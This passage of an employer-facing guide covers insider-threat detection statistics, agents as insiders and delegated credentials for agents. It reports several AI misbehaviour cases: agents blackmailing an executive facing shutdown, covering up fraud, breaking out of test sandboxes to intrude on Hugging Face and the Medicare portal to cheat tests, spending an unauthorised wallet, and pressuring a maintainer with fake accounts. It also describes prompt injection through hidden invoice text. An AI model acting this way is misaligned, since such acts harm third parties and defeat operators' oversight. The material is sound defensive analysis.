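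Signs may also occur together in impostors, but that makes little difference in this example. Even if every impostor with the first sign also had the second, precision would rise only from 9% to 11%.

Under the same rule, a missing sign counts in the worker's favour. If someone doesn't show the first sign, the likelihood ratio is 20% ÷ 99%, or about 0.2, which cuts the odds that they are an impostor to about a fifth of what they were. Investigators who write down only the suspicious findings will therefore overstate the case against a worker.

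### Signs with the same innocent cause

A consultant on a trip to Singapore might use a VPN on the hotel network, keep her home office's hours and connect remotely to her desktop computer. Security software may raise three alerts, all caused by the trip. IT staff who are on call at night can produce the same three alerts every week.

Before counting a second sign, the investigator should ask whether the innocent explanation for the first would also explain the second. In the February 2026 case of the three healthcare employees, Huntress considered VPN use unreliable on its own and checked it against working hours and documents. The working hours probably added little, because a traveller could easily have both signs. The identity card that appeared in two people's files added much more, because travel can't explain it.

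An employer can measure this overlap without any confirmed impostor cases. Among long-serving staff whom colleagues have met in person, it can calculate what share of VPN users also work odd hours. If 40% do, then for someone already flagged for a VPN, odd hours can multiply the odds of being an impostor by at most 2.5.

A company that watches more signs will also flag more honest workers. If the invented company watched 12 independent signs, each with a 1% false positive rate, about 1,100 honest workers would show at least one and about 60 would show at least two. The 76% figure applies only to two particular signs that the company chose in advance, not to any two of the 12.

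Watch lists can make weak indicators look stronger than they are. DTEX advises adding employees with performance problems to a list of "persons of interest", although it rates performance complaints low on precision. A new employee who is struggling may work late to catch up and avoid talking to colleagues out of embarrassment. Once that person is on the list, the long hours and the silence look like new evidence, even though they come from the same struggles as the performance problems.

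### What automated detectors can do

Software can compare far more signs than an analyst can. Much of the research on such software uses the CERT datasets, which are simulated workplace logs named after a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. One version has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees and another has 99 among 2,000, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). The base rate in both versions is therefore at least 99 times that of the invented company. The scripted insiders leak data, steal intellectual property or sabotage systems, so even a perfect score would not show that a detector can find someone who does the assigned work under a false name.

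The honest employees in these datasets are also unrealistic. For *Chimera* (2025), five security experts rated samples of log entries for realism and gave CERT an average of 1.78 out of 5. Logs from real people in a competition scored 4.25. The experts mainly complained that CERT's text was nearly meaningless, though its daily pattern of activity looked normal. Real employees are less predictable, so a detector tested on CERT will probably raise more false alarms in a real company than in testing.

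#### High scores and rare events

*Chimera* also tested four existing detectors on CERT and found accuracy of 87 to 97%. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector finds rare cases, because a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.95% accurate in the invented company. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) criticises earlier CERT studies for paying too little attention to false alarms, and recommends measures that combine precision and recall.

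An example from economics shows how much precision depends on the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) used the same detector on the same price series to find economic announcements among two different sets of candidate dates. The detector made no false detections when every candidate was a real announcement date, but 82% of its detections were false when only about one candidate in ten was real.

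The same thing can happen to a respectable result on CERT. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) combined several types of log, which cut false positives from about 80 a day to 6, and identified insiders with 58% precision and 81% recall. If the test covered all 1,000 employees in that version of CERT, the system wrongly flagged about 42 of the 930 honest ones, or 4.5%. At that rate, it would flag about 450 honest workers and 4 impostors in the invented company, so its precision would be below 1%.

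#### Moving to another company

Detectors learn what is normal in the company that supplied the training data. *Chimera* simulated a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, and tested detectors trained on the CERT dataset in each. Three of the four detectors flagged every record. Their precision was 30% only because 30% of the test records were malicious. All these companies were simulated, so the test doesn't show how much performance would drop between two real ones. But Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) also say in *Rising From the Ashes* that detectors rarely transfer directly, because companies differ in roles and working habits. Before acting on any alert, an employer should therefore ask the supplier for a trial on records from the employer's own staff.

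#### Google's system

The most realistic test comes from Google, which has used a detector called Facade since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Facade* that even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alerts a day in a company that logs 10 million events a day. Facade scores each access to a document, table or internal site by how far the employee's role and colleagues differ from those of the people who normally open it.

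Fifteen Google employees spent two weeks playing attackers, looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. If analysts had audited the 10 people ranked most suspicious each day, they would have found three or four of the 15 in a workforce of more than 100,000. That is much better than auditing people at random, which would almost certainly have found none. But they would have missed the other 11 or 12, and would have done up to 140 audits over the two weeks, nearly all of people who were not taking part.

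Facade would have more trouble detecting a typical impostor, who opens the files the job requires. Kantchelian and colleagues say it cannot detect misuse that looks like an employee's everyday work. They also didn't design it for AI agents, which have no meetings or managers for it to compare.

#### Language models

Language models can read messages, login records and file logs together, but false alarms remain a problem. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o each caught all 4 insider logs in a set of 385. Claude also flagged about 10% of the ordinary logs, so only 9% of the logs it flagged were insider logs. For GPT-4o, those figures were about 45% and 2%.

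*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) used one model to turn each group of ten events into risk scores and another to judge the sequence. On CERT, the best version reached 94% recall and 49% precision, but 46% of the groups tested were malicious, so flagging everything would have produced 46% precision. The figures imply that it flagged about 86% of the harmless groups, so an alert had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The harmless groups came from just before and after each attack, which may have made them unusually hard to judge, but Alghamdi and colleagues expect precision to be lower in ordinary use.

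Models with the same score can differ widely in how many innocent employees they flag. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on a simulated company, and eight received the same score for their final verdicts. Before any attack had begun, one of those eight had flagged 39 of 48 innocent employees, while most of the other seven had flagged one.

All eight models also classed the victim of an attack as suspicious or a likely threat. In the simulation, an attacker telephoned an employee called Chris, and 17 minutes later someone logged in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. The eight models connected the call to the login but still did not clear him. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did, because his normal sessions continued that day on his usual devices. An employer could also wrongly blame someone whose account was compromised or whose identity an impostor has stolen.

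Current models are stronger than most of these and may do much better. But in the invented company, a detector with 80% recall must wrongly flag no more than about 1 honest worker in 2,500 for half of its alerts to be correct. A test with 48 innocent employees is too small to show whether a model meets that limit.

#### Explanations that come with an alert

Some detectors give high scores to days that a language model predicts poorly. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) found that such a score partly reflected who the worker was. The records included organisational details and simulated personality scores as well as activity. When the score counted only how well the model predicted the activity, the AUC for distinguishing an insider's malicious days from their normal days rose from 0.684 to 0.851.

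Angdembay also examined explanations that point to patterns inside the model. The chosen patterns changed with the group of workers used for comparison. Removing them made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but the drop was no larger on days with misconduct than on normal days. An analyst should therefore check the underlying records rather than copy the software's explanation into a worker's file.

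### Matching the response to the evidence

Angdembay cites CERT's incident-response guidance, which separates noticing an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it. An employer can start with steps that barely affect an honest worker, then require more people to agree to a step as its consequences grow. The thresholds below are suggestions and should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

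| Evidence | Response | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| One weak sign, such as a VPN | Look for an explanation in records the company already holds | A security analyst following a written rule |
| A sign that the records don't explain, or two signs with different innocent causes | Talk to the worker live about the sign and about recent work | Security and human resources (HR), after asking the manager for context |
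| An unexplained sign and poor answers in the conversation | Repeat the identity check, in person if possible | Security, HR and a lawyer |
| Strong evidence from separate sources | Restrict access temporarily, on full pay | Security, HR, a lawyer and a senior manager from outside the team |

The records check might find an innocent explanation, such as an approved trip, a job in IT support or a purchase order for the suspicious device. In the invented company, the first sign would lead to about 104 of these checks, 100 of them on honest people, who would not need to be told. Because only about 4% of the people flagged would be impostors, suspending anyone on this sign alone would be indefensible.

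The live conversation should begin with an open question, such as what the device is for. The conversation is useful partly because its results depend on different things than the computer records do. A traveller with three alerts can usually explain last week's code, and a good explanation should count in her favour. Staff should also be able to bring an interpreter or answer in another way if a disability makes a live call difficult.

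A conversation with the worker may warn a real impostor, who could then copy data or delete evidence, so the security team should save the relevant logs first. It can also postpone any new access the worker was due to receive, which does little harm to an honest person.

Some employers watch a suspect more closely instead. DTEX describes organisations capturing Zoom sessions with unknown participants when they have reasonable suspicion and guidance from their lawyers. This intrudes on everyone in the meeting, so it should require the same agreement as restricting access, and the law may forbid it.

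Even with the two independent signs that have 76% precision, about one in four flagged workers would be honest. A restriction should therefore be easy to reverse and cover only what the worker could seriously damage. The employer can act on weaker evidence against a worker who can move customers' money than against one who edits a public website. If someone appears to be copying a customer database, security staff should be able to cut off access immediately, provided the others review the decision within a day.

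A rule that always requires two signs would miss some serious cases. In Flynt's simulation, the only sign of one employee's carelessness was a password left in a description of a code change, and a two-sign threshold missed it. Another employee copied, compressed and moved files on different days, so a system that checked each step separately could miss the pattern. A single strong sign, such as the same damaged identity card in two employees' files, should be enough to start an inquiry.

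The FBI recommends that IT, HR, security and managers pool what they know, because each sees different things. They should write down their observations before they hear the others' suspicions. Otherwise a manager who learns of a security alert may see a shy employee as evasive, and the security team may then count the manager's impression as independent evidence.

### Counting mistakes, including missed impostors

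To learn from its alerts, an employer has to record what triggered each one, which step the case reached and how it ended. It should mark each case as confirmed, cleared or unresolved. If someone resigns when asked to attend in person, the case is unresolved, because an honest employee may leave out of anger or because the journey is impossible. If the employer counts such resignations as confirmed impostors, its alerts will look more precise than they are.

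The employer should calculate precision separately for each sign and for new and established staff, since one overall figure may describe neither group. It should also check whether cleared cases mostly involve particular groups, such as foreign-born staff, night workers or people with disabilities. Once a check has explained an alert, the employer should not count that alert against the worker again.

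Missed impostors are harder to count because nobody knows who they are. If the police or another company later identifies one, the employer can search its old records to see which signs were present and why nobody acted. It can also plant test cases, as Google did with its volunteers. For example, an employer could ask an employee to attach a KVM-over-IP device to a work laptop without telling the analysts. Planted cases measure recall only for the methods the volunteers imitate.

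Checking a random sample of unflagged workers avoids that limitation, but it takes many checks. If all five impostors in the invented company had escaped notice, rechecking the identities of 300 randomly chosen workers would have a 14% chance of including at least one impostor. A 95% chance would require about 4,500 checks. An employer that finds nobody in a small sample has learned very little about whether it has an impostor.

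Comparing the results of two separate detection methods can give a rough estimate of how many impostors both missed. Suppose a search of laptops finds four impostors and a programme of live conversations finds three, including two of those four. The laptop search caught two of the three found through conversations, so it catches about two-thirds of impostors, and the total is probably about six. The company has found five, which leaves about one undetected. With such small numbers the estimate could easily be wrong, and it will be too low if both methods catch the same careless people. A facilitator who works under his own name and can explain the code might escape both.

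## Deciding whether to treat an AI agent as an insider

A company that installs an AI agent has no false identity to uncover, but it still has to decide whether to manage the agent like staff, with methods such as access reviews and monitoring for misuse, or like any other program.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reduce the US government's definitions of an insider threat to two elements, authorised access and actions that can do damage. An agent with a work account can meet both, and neither requires proof of intent. But most of the government's rules, like CISA's definition, refer to "a person", so Pistillo and colleagues warn that official insider programmes may not cover AI. Their paper is about government agencies and contractors that use AI on classified networks. A private company can define its own programme, so the more practical question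 for it is whether treating an agent as an insider helps.

### How an agent does harm with valid access

Outsiders can steer an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain a line in white text on a white background that tells AI systems to email the customer list to an outside address. An agent processing the invoice receives both the invoice and its operator's instructions as text, and may treat the hidden line as another instruction. An agent controlled this way resembles an employee whose account a stranger has taken over, except that the attacker needs no password because the agent already has access. If the agent also keeps long-term notes, the false instruction can stay there and affect later tasks, a risk that *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) calls memory poisoning.

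Excessive permissions make ordinary mistakes more damaging. An agent that summarises support tickets only needs to read them. If it runs on an administrator's account, it can also delete them, so a mistaken attempt to delete tickets destroys the records when it should have produced an error message.

An agent can also misunderstand its situation, sometimes because its operator has misinformed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

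Finally, an agent may pursue a goal in a way its operator would have forbidden. AI researchers call this misalignment, and training can cause it. If a scoring program rewards a correct answer without detecting that the model cheated to get it, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the result "genie behavior". The term fits an agent that does what it was asked but ignores everything the operator took for granted.

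The access logs may look the same in all four situations, so an employer that finds a deleted database has to check what the agent read, its permissions and its instructions before deciding what to fix.

### Simulated insiders

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* did much to popularise the comparison between AI agents and insiders. It put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads messages showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

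An employer can't use these rates to estimate how often a real agent would blackmail anyone. The researchers put the secret and the deadline side by side and left the agent few milder ways to protect its goal. Some models also treated the scenario as a possible test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Developers have since replaced all these models.

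A follow-up, *I must delete the evidence* (2026), tested whether agents would serve their company when its interests conflicted with the law, whereas the earlier study tested whether they would turn against the company. It found agents that explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. A manager watching for disloyalty would have missed this, even though the company could be prosecuted for what its agent did.

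The same paper criticises an earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI for testing whether an agent would secretly report illegal activity to the authorities without specifying what the agent should have done. Pistillo and colleagues count such reporting as a possible leak. But a human employee who reports a crime may have legal protection, and many people would approve. An employer could avoid some of this difficulty by telling the agent in advance who in the company should hear about suspected wrongdoing.

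Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that misbehave in adversarial tests will not necessarily do so at work. Since they wrote, however, agents have caused several real incidents without a scenario designed to provoke them.

### What agents did in 2026

#### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were taking a hacking test in July with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have. Although the agents were supposed to stay off the internet, they got online, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for the test answers.

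AI agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They also obtained a limited amount of private data there and gained credentials to the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

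OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on the test. None of its models had solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they put in more effort. Most already had the correct answer but believed, from material they had found online, that the test would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the intrusion.

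Some agents' written reasoning shows that they had noticed the problem. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then added "Yet goal solution." Another paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and a different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, the same weakness that prompt injection exploits.

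#### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other cases

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines breached a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The portal published statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached files that were not public (Pogorelec, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and said its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation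 (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes several:

| What the agent was doing | What it did without permission |
|---|---|
| A research task | Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused its request |
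| A task that required a payment | Paid with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it |
| Looking up public data | Entered internal systems and changed them |
| Grading another model's work | Tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found |

The agent that used the wallet questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". The agent that downloaded the hospital data repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical. An automated grader marked some of that agent's responses correct, so cheating may sometimes have earned a reward.

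OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and outsiders have found at least one that it had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers discovered roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The 19 cases therefore show what agents can do but cannot be used to estimate how often they do it.

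#### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident. In July it found that agents attempting one of its hacking challenges had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the other two.

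In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

An employer that replaces the model behind an agent may get very different behaviour from the same account doing the same task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. Such actions occurred in one of the 79 runs that used other models. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

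UK AISI later repeated the challenge in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. An employer therefore can't find out what an agent will do by asking it whether an action would be wrong.

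#### What these cases mean for an ordinary employer

Most of these agents were taking hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and some had tasks that may have been impossible. A company that uses an agent to process invoices creates none of those conditions. The Medicare case is more worrying for such a company because researching public spending is normal office work.

Incidents this severe appear to be rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million of its own transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found only the four incidents described earlier. But the transcripts came from Anthropic's tests, training and internal work, so the search doesn't show how often such incidents happen with customers' agents.

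The agents were also outsiders to most of their victims. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia had given them an account. They were insiders only at OpenAI, where they misused research systems they had legitimate reasons to use. That part of the Hugging Face case is the best evidence for treating agents as insiders. The rest shows that an employer's agent could harm other organisations.

### Evidence from companies that use agents

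METR, which evaluates AI models independently, collected 24 incidents from public documents for *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and believes that most of the 24 incidents occurred during real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies anonymously shared two more incidents. Anthropic may account for so many only because it publishes more detail than other developers.

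The largest figure comes from a survey sponsored by the security company Trellix and reported in October 2026. It covered 600 chief information security officers at employers with more than 1,000 workers, across most regions of the world. According to Pogorelec, 95% of the companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past 12 months, and 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk.

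The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it covers any incident with a link to AI, however minor. The phrase "other autonomous system" could also include software that most people would not call an agent. Of the 600 companies, 587 reported some kind of insider incident, so the survey evidently used a broad definition of "incident" as well.

Those 587 companies attributed 43% of their incidents, on average, to carelessness or accidents by employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by people in those groups, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. These categories can overlap. If an employee carelessly gives an agent administrator access and the agent deletes a database, one company might blame the employee and another the agent. The percentages are averages, so they don't show how many incidents AI caused in total.

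The wording of the questions could change the results considerably. The only question Pogorelec reproduces is about barriers to "adopting AI or automation to manage insider risk", which is a different subject. Trellix sells security products and has an interest in showing that the problem is common. The survey is reasonable evidence that large companies already include agents in their insider programmes, but weak evidence of how much damage agents do.

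The respondents estimated that they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight hours to respond. Those estimates can only cover incidents that somebody noticed. OpenAI, which has unusually good records of its own agents, did not discover some of its June incidents until August or September.

### Where the comparison with people holds

An AI agent can have authorised access, just as a human insider does. A firewall that keeps strangers out does little to stop an agent that already has an account, so the employer has to consider what the agent could do with its access.

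Agents also accumulate permissions the way staff do. An employee who moves from payroll to sales may keep payroll access because nobody remembers to remove it. An agent that needed a customer database for one project can keep its access for years, and is even less likely than an employee to report that it no longer needs it.

Separation of duties also applies to AI agents, but the second approver for a large payment should be a person. Companies often require one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it because two people are less likely to make the same mistake or agree to commit fraud. Two copies of the same model may share the same flaws, and the Hugging Face agents cooperated even though nobody had asked them to. A separate AI system can also miss misconduct, as the grader did when it approved some of the hospital-data agent's answers.

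### Where it fails

Much of what employers know about human insiders doesn't apply to agents.

| What employers rely on with people | Why it does not work with agents | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of motive, such as debts or a grudge | An agent has no finances or career | Checking whether the task is possible and whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop |
| Fear of dismissal | An agent has no wages or reputation to lose | Limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation |
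| Normal working hours | An agent can run all night or for days | Comparing its activity with its assigned task |
| Background checks | A new model has no work history | Testing each version on the job it will do |
| One identity per body | Many copies can share an account, and one agent can create several accounts | A separate record for each running copy |

The threat of dismissal may even make an agent behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation, agents turned to blackmail after learning that they were going to be shut down. The scenario was artificial, but an employer has no reason to expect threats to improve an agent's behaviour.

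Monitoring rules designed for people can also produce useless alerts. Many agents would trigger DTEX's alert for very long, busy sessions while doing what their owners wanted.

Testing is the closest equivalent of a background check for an AI agent, but researchers disagree about how much it can reveal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals, passes every audit and does good work until something unusual happens. The survey calls this analogy "precise" and concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent.

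That conclusion follows from the paper's definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly during tests, so it doesn't show that most misaligned agents would pass. Mythos 5 misbehaved during a test, as did the agents in the Hugging Face case. Tests are worth running, but passing them doesn't prove that an agent is safe.

Agents are also easier to test and pause than employees. UK AISI could put Mythos 5 through copies of the same situation and compare the results, which nobody can do with an employee. An employer can also pause an agent on weak evidence, because a false alarm delays the work but doesn't harm an innocent worker or their reputation. The employer can therefore accept a much higher false positive rate for agents than for staff.

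That advantage disappears if the agent works through an employee's account. The logs then show the employee's name, and an investigator may blame that person for something the agent did.

### Is an agent just software?

One objection to treating an agent as an insider is that it is a program, and its owner is responsible for what it does. If a badly configured backup script deletes a database, the company fixes the script, restricts its permissions and asks who approved it, but doesn't call it an insider. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. On this view, a company that manages its permissions well doesn't need a new category for agents.

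The 2026 incidents partly support the objection. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that let agents go online, and on tasks that were too difficult or impossible. Both are failures by the people who ran the tests. Many AI and security experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the incidents raised questions about the companies' practices. Talk of a "rogue agent" can distract from those questions, just as blaming a junior employee can distract from a lack of supervision.

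Ordinary software usually repeats the behaviour its programmers wrote, while an agent chooses its own steps. A backup script may delete the wrong files, but it won't search for somebody else's password when it is denied access, as an agent might. Lazer and colleagues say that most existing controls assume AI systems are short-lived, narrow in scope or supervised by a person. Schuett (2026) argues in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* that traditional controls are not enough for agents that can improvise with legitimate credentials.

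Improvisation also makes testing less reliable. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs of the UK AISI challenge, or 21%. If each run had the same chance of misbehavior, an employer that tried the task five times would have a 31% chance of seeing no misconduct.

*Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* (Firoz, 2026) reports that Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, said frontier models "cannot be trusted" because training rewards results and does not teach a particular organisation's norms. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to treat models as insider risks and keep security controls outside the model. Microsoft sells such controls, but its reasoning is consistent with what OpenAI found in its own agents.

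Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. Comparing an agent to an insider helps an employer predict what could go wrong, since the agent may use its access in ways nobody planned. But responsibility should stay with the people who chose the agent, set its task and gave it access. Many security chiefs seem unsure who those people are. In Trellix's survey, 69% worried about their own liability for insider incidents and 74% said their board did not clearly understand the risk.

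An employer doesn't need to treat every AI tool as an insider. Lazer and colleagues rank AI systems by autonomy, from those that only answer requests to those that plan, act and learn continuously. The treatments below are suggestions based on that ranking.

| What the system can do | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Answer one request at a time | A chatbot that drafts an email for someone to send | Ordinary software security and rules on confidential data |
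| Use tools in a fixed order | A program that reads invoices and fills in a form | Ordinary software security, plus tests with hidden instructions |
| Plan its own steps with little supervision | A coding agent that can change the company's software | Include it in the insider programme, with a named owner |
| Plan, act and learn continuously | An agent that manages accounts for months | The same, with repeated tests and human approval for serious actions |

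Access matters as well as autonomy. An agent that plans its own work but can read only public web pages can expose little company data, although the Medicare case shows that it could still harm someone else. A simple tool that can move customers' money deserves more attention than its position in the table suggests.

A company can apply these distinctions only to agents it knows about. In the Trellix survey, 63% of security chiefs said they could not see well enough how employees were using AI tools, so some companies probably have unassessed agents working through staff accounts.

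## Giving agents identities, limits and records

An employer has to find its agents before it can control them. It can then make one person responsible for each agent, give the agent its own credentials, limit its access to what the task requires, record and review its actions, and revoke its access when the task ends. The order matters because nobody reviews the permissions of an agent the employer hasn't found, and a log can't show which of five agents deleted a file if all five use one account.

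### Finding agents and naming an owner

When Microsoft released a preview of Entra Agent ID, its agent-identity service, in May 2025, it learned that few organisations knew how many agents they had. Microsoft argues that without an inventory, organisations can only guess at how to govern their agents.

No single search will find every agent. The login service lists the outside applications that staff have allowed to read their email or files, and a software inventory shows coding agents on company laptops. Cloud accounts and code repositories hold the keys that agents use to reach other systems. Expense claims may show subscriptions that the IT department never approved. An agent on an employee's home computer may not appear in any of these records, so the employer should also ask staff what they run and promise not to punish anyone who answers.

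Each entry in the inventory should list the agent's purpose and owner, the accounts and data it can reach, and the date its access ends. It should also list the model and version, since a new model can behave very differently in the same account.

An agent's owner should be one named employee who can explain what the agent is for, approve changes to its access and switch it off. Microsoft's identity service has a "sponsor" role for this person. When the owner leaves, the company should give the agent a new owner or suspend it the same day.

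Jai Dargan, who runs the identity company Hydden, points out that quarterly access reviews will miss an agent that existed for only a minute (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). A company can instead register the program that creates such agents, give it an owner, and have it label each agent it starts.

### Giving each agent its own credentials

Many companies have not reached this step. Stojan cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which reports that 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under a person's identity, and 68% cannot reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs. These figures are rough because the note pools vendor-sponsored surveys, and the Alliance describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed.

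If several agents share an account, the employer can't shut one out without stopping the others. If an agent uses an employee's password, it can open everything the employee can.

OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, is the usual way to let one program use another without handing over a password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, companies that apply OAuth 2.0 to agents unmodified end up either letting the agent reuse the employee's token, so that it looks like the employee, or giving it a permanent key with far more access than it needs.

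### How delegated authority works

An access token is a short digital record that a program shows to a service to prove what it may do. In the better arrangement, which engineers call "on behalf of", the agent gets a token of its own in four steps:

1. The employee signs in and agrees that the agent may do a certain task.
2. The agent sends its own credential and the employee's token to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
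3. The server checks both against the company's rules and issues a new token. One field (called "sub") identifies the employee, and another ("act") identifies the agent.
4. The agent presents the new token to the service it wants to use, which checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the permissions before doing anything.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this with impersonation, in which an agent clicks through a website as the user and the site's operator has no way to tell that it is an agent. The white paper comes from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains login standards.

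OAuth also has extensions that limit what a token can be used for. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists resource indicators, which restrict a token to a particular service, and Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry detailed permissions such as a payee and a maximum amount. The service still has to enforce those details, since a payment system that ignores the amount field can still pay more than the maximum.

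Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. A ten-minute lifetime limits the damage. Tying the token to a cryptographic key that only the agent holds makes a stolen copy useless without the key. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second agent should get its own token, so that the log shows the whole chain of delegation, and that token should carry fewer permissions.

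### One payment in two logs

Suppose Maria, an accounts clerk, has an agent that pays invoices. At 09:41 it pays a supplier $3,200. The log entry depends on how the agent signed in.

| Log entry | Agent using Maria's password | Agent holding a delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Maria | Maria |
| Agent | Nothing recorded | Invoice agent, copy 12 |
| Action | Paid invoice 4821, $3,200 | Paid invoice 4821, $3,200 |
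| Permissions | Everything in Maria's role | Pay suppliers at the bank details on file, up to $5,000 |
| Task | Nothing recorded | Invoice run, 3 December |
| Access ends | When Maria's session ends, and again at every new login | 09:50 |

The next day an attacker sends an invoice with hidden text that tells AI systems to change the supplier's bank details before paying. The agent follows the instruction. If it has Maria's password, and her role includes editing supplier records, the log lists Maria as the person who changed the bank details and sent $3,200 to the new account a few seconds later. An investigator could reasonably suspect her of fraud.

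If the agent has the delegated token, the payment system rejects the change to the bank details because the token doesn't include that permission. The log shows a rejected request from copy 12 of the invoice agent, and the agent's owner can look for the cause before any money goes to the attacker.

### Setting limits, keeping records and revoking access

An agent that pays invoices needs a limit on its daily total as well as on each payment. With only a $5,000 limit per payment, it could still spend $1 million in a day by making 200 payments.

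The agent can ask for permission to make a payment above the limit. *AI Identity* describes a procedure called CIBA, in which the agent sends its request directly to the company's login service. The service sends a prompt to a device the employee registered earlier, and issues the token only if the employee approves. The prompt has to show the payee and the amount, or the employee can't judge the request. People who get dozens of prompts a day will start approving them unread, so the employer should reserve prompts for actions that would be hard to undo.

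An agent can also gain access while it works. A supplier's portal might give it the link and password to a shared folder, but permission to use the portal doesn't determine whether it may open the folder. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* treats this as a separate decision, to be made when the new resource appears. Refusing by default is safest, although the agent will then stop more often to ask for help.

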